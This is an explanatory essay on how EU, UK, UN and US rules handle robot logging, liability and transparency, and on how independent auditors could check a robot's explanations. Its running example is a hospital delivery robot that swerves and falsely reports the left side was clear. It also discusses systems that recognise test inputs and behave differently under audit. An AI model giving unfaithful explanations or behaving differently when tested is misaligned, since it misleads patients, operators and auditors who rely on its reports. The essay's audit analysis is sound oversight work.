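The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives makers a financial reason to have their robots record data, but does not require it. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software counts as a product, and makers can be liable for defects that their updates introduce.

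Someone who sues under the directive has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so she can be compensated even when the culpability gap remains and nobody involved is to blame.

It is hard for her to prove a defect in a machine she can't inspect. The directive deals with this in two stages. First, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the log consisted of codes such as 0020.

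Second, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that the product was probably defective.

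To rebut the presumption, the maker needs evidence, such as a log showing that the delivery robot's sensors were working and that the hospital had switched off a safety feature. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, the second situation includes a product without the means of logging required by law. A maker that left out the machinery log could therefore find it harder to win in court, as well as facing action from regulators.

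This is a stronger incentive than most roadmaps offer, but detailed records can also prove the patient's case. A maker that expects its logs to be embarrassing might therefore record only the legal minimum and delete it as soon as the law allows. It has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so the patient may be unable to get the deleted data. She could still rely on technical complexity, but she would first have to show that a defect was likely.

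The two laws may also conflict. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to record safety data "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request. A maker might argue that this prevents a court from giving the data to a patient. The word probably limits only the purpose of the recording requirement and does not stop a court from using data that already exists as evidence, but judges will have to settle this.

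### The hospital robot under the EU rules

Suppose the delivery robot is a new model that went on sale in March 2027 and detects people with a neural network that continues to learn. It knocks down the patient that June.

The hospital should have instructions that describe the robot's remaining risks. If a supervisor was on duty, the robot should also have sent warnings of any danger it detected, though it could not warn of a patient it had not detected. If the assessor considered it relevant to a delivery robot, the operators could also expect to know in advance that the robot was going to turn left, and why.

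An official investigator can request the safety-decision data until June 2028. The data might show that the network detected no one on the left, but without a picture the investigator might not learn why it missed the woman there.

The patient has no right to an explanation under the AI Act and cannot demand the log under the Machinery Regulation. Data protection law may let her ask for pictures she appears in, if the hospital or the maker still has them. Otherwise she has to sue. She normally has three years from when she learns of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the maker may delete the safety data after one year. Her lawyer should therefore immediately ask the maker to preserve it. If she waited until 2029, the maker could have deleted the most useful evidence without breaking the recording rule.

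If the same model had gone on sale in November 2026, neither the one-year log nor the new liability rules would apply, so the investigator would depend on whatever the maker had chosen to record.

### Cars have recorders, but mostly for crashes

Regulators have required more of vehicles than of other robots. New cars and vans in the EU have had to carry an event data recorder since July 2024. Under UN Regulation No. 160, the recorder stores data such as speed and braking from about the last five seconds before a crash. EU law requires the data to be anonymous and allows national authorities to obtain it only for accident research and analysis. The recorder can show that a car braked late, but not how its software classified a pedestrian.

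UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, requires a separate recorder. The recorder stores the time when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Its main use is to establish whether a person or the system was driving. When the system prompts the driver to take over, the recorder must also store a reason from a short list, such as a system failure. Few laws require a machine to log a reason, and this requirement doesn't cover driving decisions such as steering.

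A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. A UN working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it that June. Makers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. They would also have to fit a recorder, monitor their vehicles in use and report dangerous events, and authorities would audit how they manage safety. Authorities would learn much more about the system as a whole, though a sound safety case need not include a reason for each manoeuvre.

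Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter about what companies tell the authorities. The government plans to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Each self-driving vehicle will need a company that answers for how it drives, and the government can require that company to collect and share data. Government-appointed inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. A company that withholds safety information, or gives false information, can commit a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. These rules address the kind of incomplete account Cruise gave in San Francisco. The Act does not require anyone to test an explanation that the vehicle itself produces.

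The United States relies on crash reports from companies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, in the version that took effect in June 2025, applies to crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report the most serious of these within five days. The regulator publishes much of the data, but companies can ask it to keep their written account of the crash confidential. The order requires companies to report what they know but does not require the car to record why it acted.

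### The rules side by side

| Law | What someone must record or report | Who may see it | Are reasons required? | Must anyone check that the reasons are true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 13 and 19 (from August 2028 for products) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; logs kept for at least six months | The maker, the deployer and authorities | Not in the log; instructions must help deployers interpret the output | No, though the instructions must be correct |
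| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing extra | The person affected | Yes, for certain decisions by deployers | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions and safety software versions for five years; some safety decisions for one year | Authorities, on request | Some robots must tell operators why they plan to act, where relevant | Not expressly |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | The claimant, if a court orders disclosure | No | No, but a court can examine them as evidence |
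| UN Regulation No. 160 | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | Authorities in the EU, for accident research | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | When the system was driving, handovers and emergency manoeuvres | Depends on national law | Yes, a code for each request to take over | No |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Data on the system's operation; dangerous events in use | Mainly approval authorities | Not for each manoeuvre | No, but authorities assess the safety case |
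| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whatever the detailed regulations require | Authorities and inspectors | Not in the Act itself | No, but false safety information from a company can be a crime |
| US Standing General Order | Reports of certain crashes | The regulator and, in part, the public | No | No |

### Do makers have too many duties or too few?

Industry's strongest practical complaint is about timing. Makers can most easily show they comply with the AI Act by following official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A company that designed a logging system before the logging standard existed might have to rebuild it. The omnibus cites the missing standards as a reason for the delay, which is hard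 to dispute.

A broader objection is that the duties are excessive regardless of when they start. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus mostly bought time, with changes that were "more cosmetic than real". If so, the hospital might wait longer and pay more for a useful robot because of the paperwork required of its maker. Machinery makers complained more specifically that they would have to satisfy two overlapping laws. One recital of the omnibus acknowledges that the laws "might lead to overlaps", but another describes the AI Act as complementing product safety laws without duplicating them.

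Trade unions think the machinery exemption went too far. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They object that the machinery rules have nothing equivalent to the AI Act's requirements, and that replacements may not apply until August 2028. They add that standards can help in the meantime but cannot create protections that the law lacks.

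*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives a calmer account, in which the protection has moved to another law rather than disappeared. Both accounts are partly right. The Machinery Regulation already has some rules for AI, including the one-year record of safety decisions, so the unions overstate the gap in logging. Their concerns about training data and quality management are better founded. They do not mention that, even if the forklift in their example kept the required record, the regulation would give the driver and the safety representative no right to see it.

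Consumer groups focus on the people a decision affects. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation. Both discuss Article 86, but the argument applies at least as well to someone injured by a robot.

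Makers can reasonably object to a general right to see logs, because logs may contain trade secrets and pictures of other patients. The Product Liability Directive already addresses this by letting a court limit what the maker discloses and who sees it. Regulators could require makers to give an injured person similar access without a lawsuit. They could also require makers to have evidence that a robot's explanations are true. Either duty would cost money, but neither would duplicate an existing one.

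## Who should check a robot's transparency, and what access do they need?

An independent body should check a robot's transparency, because the maker has too much to gain from a good result. The checker must at least be able to run the robot in situations it chooses and compare the robot's explanations with its actions. To find out why the robot made a particular decision, the checker usually needs the robot's logs as well. If a neural network made the decision, the checker may need access to the network itself.

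### Makers, certifiers, regulators and investigators

| Who checks | What they can see | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Everything, including failures during development | To sell the robot and avoid lawsuits |
| A private certifier | Whatever its contract with the maker allows, usually before sale | To protect its reputation, but also to keep the maker as a customer |
| A public regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, often mainly documents | To protect the public, with limited staff and money |
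| An independent accident investigator | The robot, its logs and the witnesses, but only after an accident | To prevent another accident |

The maker can test the robot most cheaply, so it should do most of the testing. But a hospital can't rely on the maker's results alone. Cruise, for example, had video of its car dragging a pedestrian but submitted a report that left out the dragging. A practical compromise is for an outsider to repeat some of the maker's tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for the most advanced AI companies, partly because it can expose a company that reports only its favourable results.

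*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors' independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same organisation gets 1, and an outside firm that the maker pays gets 2. A regulator, an insurer or a "notified body" gets 3. Notified bodies approve products under EU law, but a 3 seems too high for them because manufacturers normally choose and pay them.

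The audit's overall grade is the lowest of three scores, which cover the auditor's independence, the evidence, and whether the auditor relies on the same AI as the system it is auditing. A regulator would therefore lose much of the benefit of its independence if it used the robot's own language model to judge the robot's explanations. The proposal lets AI systems gather evidence but requires a named person to issue the verdict.

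In *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, Winfield and Studley (2023) found no agency responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes. A British hospital is a workplace, so the delivery robot would probably come under the Health and Safety Executive, which both regulates workplaces and investigates industrial accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates road accidents but does not regulate road safety. A separate investigator is better because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the accident.

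### Seven inspections of a prototype

Araiza-Illan and colleagues want specific people to be accountable during each of five phases of a robot's life: manufacture, preparation for use, updates, operation and maintenance. They recommend that an accountable, independent organisation use at least seven procedures to verify the prototype, including any parts from other companies, before the robot enters a public space. The table applies these procedures to a delivery robot that always turns left when it meets a trolley and then reports that the left side was clear.

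| Procedure | Could it expose the false explanation? |
|---|---|
| Look at and listen to the robot, both switched off and running | Only by luck |
| Test it in normal and abnormal conditions, and keep the data | Yes, if the testers block the left side and ask the robot for its reason |
| Compare measurements with the specified limits | Only if the specification sets a limit for false explanations |
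| Examine circuit diagrams and layout drawings | Rarely, though they might show that no sensor faces left |
| Examine the software | Yes, if a programmer wrote the rule for turning left; a neural network has no such rule to read |
| Review the risk assessment for each task | No, but it could persuade somebody to run the right test |
| Examine the other documents | No, though they might show that the maker never tested the explanations |

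In the roadmap, these procedures are meant to establish safety, functionality and reliability. They do not include testing a robot's explanations, but inspectors could easily add this to the practical tests. Inspectors can also learn something from the software of a robot that runs on a neural network. If a separate program writes the explanations and receives no information from the network that steers the robot, the explanations can only be guesses about why the network steered as it did.

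### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can choose inputs and observe outputs. *White-box* access also covers the network's weights and activations, and *grey-box* access covers some of this information. *Outside-the-box* access covers records of how the developers built and tested the system. Access to a robot's logs is useful enough to count as a separate kind.

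| What the auditor has | Test | Possible finding about the swerve | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's behaviour | Stage encounters and compare explanations with actions | The robot still turns left when somebody is there | A cause that nobody thought to vary |
| Logs | Replay the recorded decision and compare the logged reason with the sensor readings | The logged reason is "left side clear", but the scanner had detected someone | A false reason that happens to fit the readings |
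| The model itself | Change its written reasoning or internal features and rerun it | Changing "the left side is clear" to "someone is on the left" makes no difference | Information that the network stores in several places |
| Development records | Read the training methods, data and earlier test results | Training rewarded speed much more than keeping away from people | Whether the finished robot behaves accordingly |

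Auditors who can only observe behaviour have to compare many cases. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. Someone he rejects can confirm that she is wearing white shoes, but not that he rejects everyone who wears them. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote system can never expose such a lie, because some innocent rule would always give the same answer in that one case. To catch the bouncer, somebody has to find another person in white shoes whom he lets in.

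They estimated how many comparisons this might take using neural networks that rated bank customers as good or bad credit risks. Changing a customer's age, employment, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed the rating in 4.25% of cases. The probability that *n* comparisons all miss the hidden cause is therefore

(1 − 0.0425)ⁿ

The chance that an auditor detects nothing falls below 1% after 107 comparisons. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 for 99% confidence, but 160 comparisons give 99.9%.) Changing only sex and marital status altered the rating in 0.27% of cases, so an auditor testing those attributes would need about 1,700 comparisons for 99% confidence.

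Each comparison for the delivery robot would take two staged encounters. At five minutes per encounter, 107 comparisons would take about 18 hours and 1,700 would take more than 280. An auditor who already suspects the robot never checks its left side needs only a few runs with that side blocked. Auditors need the large numbers of comparisons when they are searching for a cause nobody suspects, and running the software in a simulator would make that search much faster.

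Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too weak, even with many tests. A developer who knows the tests can correct the robot's behaviour in those cases without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access can also show that a network lacks a piece of information. If the delivery robot's activations contained no trace of whether the left side was occupied, its explanation "I turned because the left was clear" could not be true. The auditor would have to search thoroughly, because a weak probe might miss information that is there.

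Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests examine the actual system that people will use, which matters because the same training data and methods can produce models that behave differently. Auditors can also apply one standard test to many systems without learning any trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider full access often unnecessary, but they accept that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

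They use Facebook to show why development records are useful. Around 2017, the company began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. This amplified emotional content, and its own researchers found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked about their effects much earlier. Similarly, if the delivery robot's training heavily penalised late deliveries, an auditor would have good reason to test whether it swerves when it should stop.

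Both papers are partly right about robots. Staged encounters should be compulsory, because the robot's behaviour is what matters to the patient. But Cen and Alur go too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. Slack and colleagues built programs that recognised test inputs and behaved differently on them. A maker could also supply one version for testing and sell another.

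Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that depend on access, effort and how far the auditor trusts the company. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks or months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The second level takes at least several months and can detect carelessness, but not sophisticated fraud. Only the top two levels aim to catch deliberate deception, and as of January 2026 they thought the highest was not yet feasible. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. These figures are for the most advanced AI companies, but even a fraction of that could be more than a small robot maker can afford.

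The amount of evidence should therefore depend on the risk. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) would accept a single method for a low-risk property but require independent methods to agree for a high-risk one. For the delivery robot, a certifier might combine a formal proof about its decision rules with staged encounters in a corridor, which could expose a sensor failure that the proof does not cover.

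### When an update makes the check out of date

Suppose version 4.1 of the delivery robot's software checks that the left side is clear before the robot swerves, and a certifier confirms this. The maker removes the check in version 4.2 because it causes too many unnecessary stops, but does not change the "why" function. The robot still reports that it turned because the left side was clear, even though it no longer checks.

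Smaller changes can also invalidate an audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the settings around a model, such as its instructions, filters and tools. These changes can alter the model's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. On a robot, a new speed limit or a different camera angle might have a similar effect. A robot that continues to learn can change without any update, so auditors can't rely on release dates to decide when to test it again.

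The most direct remedy is to repeat the tests. The certifier could keep a set of staged encounters and run them after every significant update, comparing the robot's movements and explanations with the earlier results. Retesting takes time, and a maker should not have to leave a dangerous fault in place while waiting for approval. The maker could install an urgent fix immediately and limit the robot to quiet corridors until the tests are complete.

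Monitoring can detect changes between tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of a company's management, a review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Chance and colleagues point out that a monitor also needs a way to determine what correct behaviour is. On the delivery robot, a separate sensor could check the left side whenever the robot said that side was clear. This would reveal false statements about the corridor, but wouldn't reveal that the robot ignores the left side if that side is usually clear.

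Signed version records help people confirm that an audit still applies. The maker computes a short code from the approved software and weights and signs it, and the robot recomputes the code from its installed copy each time it starts. If the codes differ, the robot is not running the approved version. After an accident involving a robot that learns, investigators would also need a copy of its weights from the time of the accident. A network with 3 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes, so daily copies would need about 2.2 terabytes a year.

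### From benchmarks to certificates

Winfield and Studley describe a benchmark as a standardised test that works as an informal standard. For example, the US standards agency NIST builds obstacle courses for mobile robots from wood so that other laboratories can copy them cheaply. A formal standard goes through a recognised body's process of consensus and approval. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements, which usually come from standards.

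The same sequence could work for explanations. Researchers could design a cheap model corridor with a trolley and a movable dummy, and count how often a robot's stated reason passes a test. A standards body could then set a pass mark, and certifiers could apply it.

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, extends ordinary safety assessment to *ethical hazards*, possible sources of harm to psychological well-being, society or the environment. The 2016 edition lists 20 of them, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy. For each hazard, the maker considers who is exposed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, then chooses a measure to reduce the risk and a way to verify that the measure works.

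One hazard for the delivery robot is that nurses may believe it checks for people when it does not. The maker could reduce this risk by generating explanations from the control program, then test them by blocking the left side. An ethical risk assessment can therefore give a maker a reason to test explanations even though IEEE 7001 does not require such tests.

Winfield and Studley classify BS 8611 as a guideline, which does not require any specific course of action. A certifier can confirm that the maker assessed the robot's risks and acted on the assessment, but has no fixed requirements to measure the robot against. The maker may also underestimate the risks of its own product, so an outsider should review its risk ratings.

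### The ARC proposal

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a system for approving robots that are already in commercial use. The proposal appeared in September 2026 and has three layers:

- *ASIMOV-Agentic*, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, assesses whether the AI model respects physical safety limits.
- *CRAB* assesses the whole robot on eight abilities, including "decision transparency".
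- *LEA* authorises one particular robot to do one kind of task at one site.

The proposal comes from Wybe Labs, a company that also wrote CRAB and LEA and could benefit if hospitals or regulators adopted them. Google DeepMind develops both the tests and AI models for robots. Eide and Holt do want independent, accredited reviewers to do the CRAB assessments, and they say that ARC is not an established certification system.

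CRAB's transparency criteria include whether a robot's stated reasoning is consistent with its behaviour. This goes further than IEEE 7001's check that a "why" function exists. But like the consistency checks on driving models, it does not test whether the stated reasoning caused the behaviour. Eide and Holt also have not fully worked out how to design the test situations, score the results or ensure that different assessors agree.

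Approval under the proposed scheme depends on more than a single total. In an invented example, a meal-delivery robot has a weighted average of 857 and scores 870 for transparency, but receives only conditional approval because its score of 720 for handling unfamiliar situations is below a minimum of 750.

Under LEA, how much autonomy a robot may have depends on how its software changes. A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through tested updates, may operate with considerable autonomy. One that learns on site may have less, and one that learns from a whole fleet normally less still. If a robot stops meeting its conditions, its authorisation is automatically suspended. In the hospital case, harm to a vulnerable patient would automatically revoke the authorisation and require a report.

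Before a robot can work with some independence near people in a care home, it needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently, a robot that needs help at three times that rate would still pass about 20% of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds. The thresholds also don't measure whether the robot's explanations are true.

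### Secrets, attackers and predictable robots

Makers have good reasons to resist wide access. Casper and colleagues accept that a leaked model could expose trade secrets and enable misuse. White-box access also makes it easier to design inputs that make a system fail, which could help an attacker as well as an auditor.

But auditors can examine a model without taking it away. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

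- A remote interface can let auditors run tests on the model without copying its weights. They could develop the tests on a mock version first.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the maker's premises. International nuclear inspectors already make site visits.
- Contracts and professional rules can punish auditors who leak information or have conflicts of interest.

The remote interface needs careful design, because some combinations of internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Chance and colleagues propose building "observability points" into the software, which would show enough of the robot's internal state to check a decision without revealing sensitive algorithms. For the delivery robot, such a point might show whether the steering program had received any reading from the left side. Someone other than the maker should help choose these points, because the maker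 could leave out the most revealing information.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors should have unrestricted access to information about a company's structure, since much of it is already public or nearly so. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

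People may also exploit a robot if they know exactly what it will do. A thief who knew that the delivery robot always stops for people could trap it in a quiet corridor and take the medicines. The right level of predictability differs between groups, so the hospital could keep the delivery times and lock details secret. It should not try to hide that the robot stops for people, because patients need to know this and a thief could find out by stepping in front of it.

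Access can vary by role in the same way:

- Patients and visitors get warnings of the robot's movements and, after an accident, a truthful explanation.
- Nurses also learn its usual behaviour and limits.
- The hospital gets its own copy of the logs and the version records.
- Certifiers get the robot, the logs and supervised access to the model.
- Accident investigators get the exact software, weights and data from the time of the accident, under a duty of confidentiality.

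Under this arrangement, patients depend on checks they cannot repeat. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A certificate for the delivery robot should state whether the certifier only watched it pass trolleys, or also blocked its way and examined the program that steers it.
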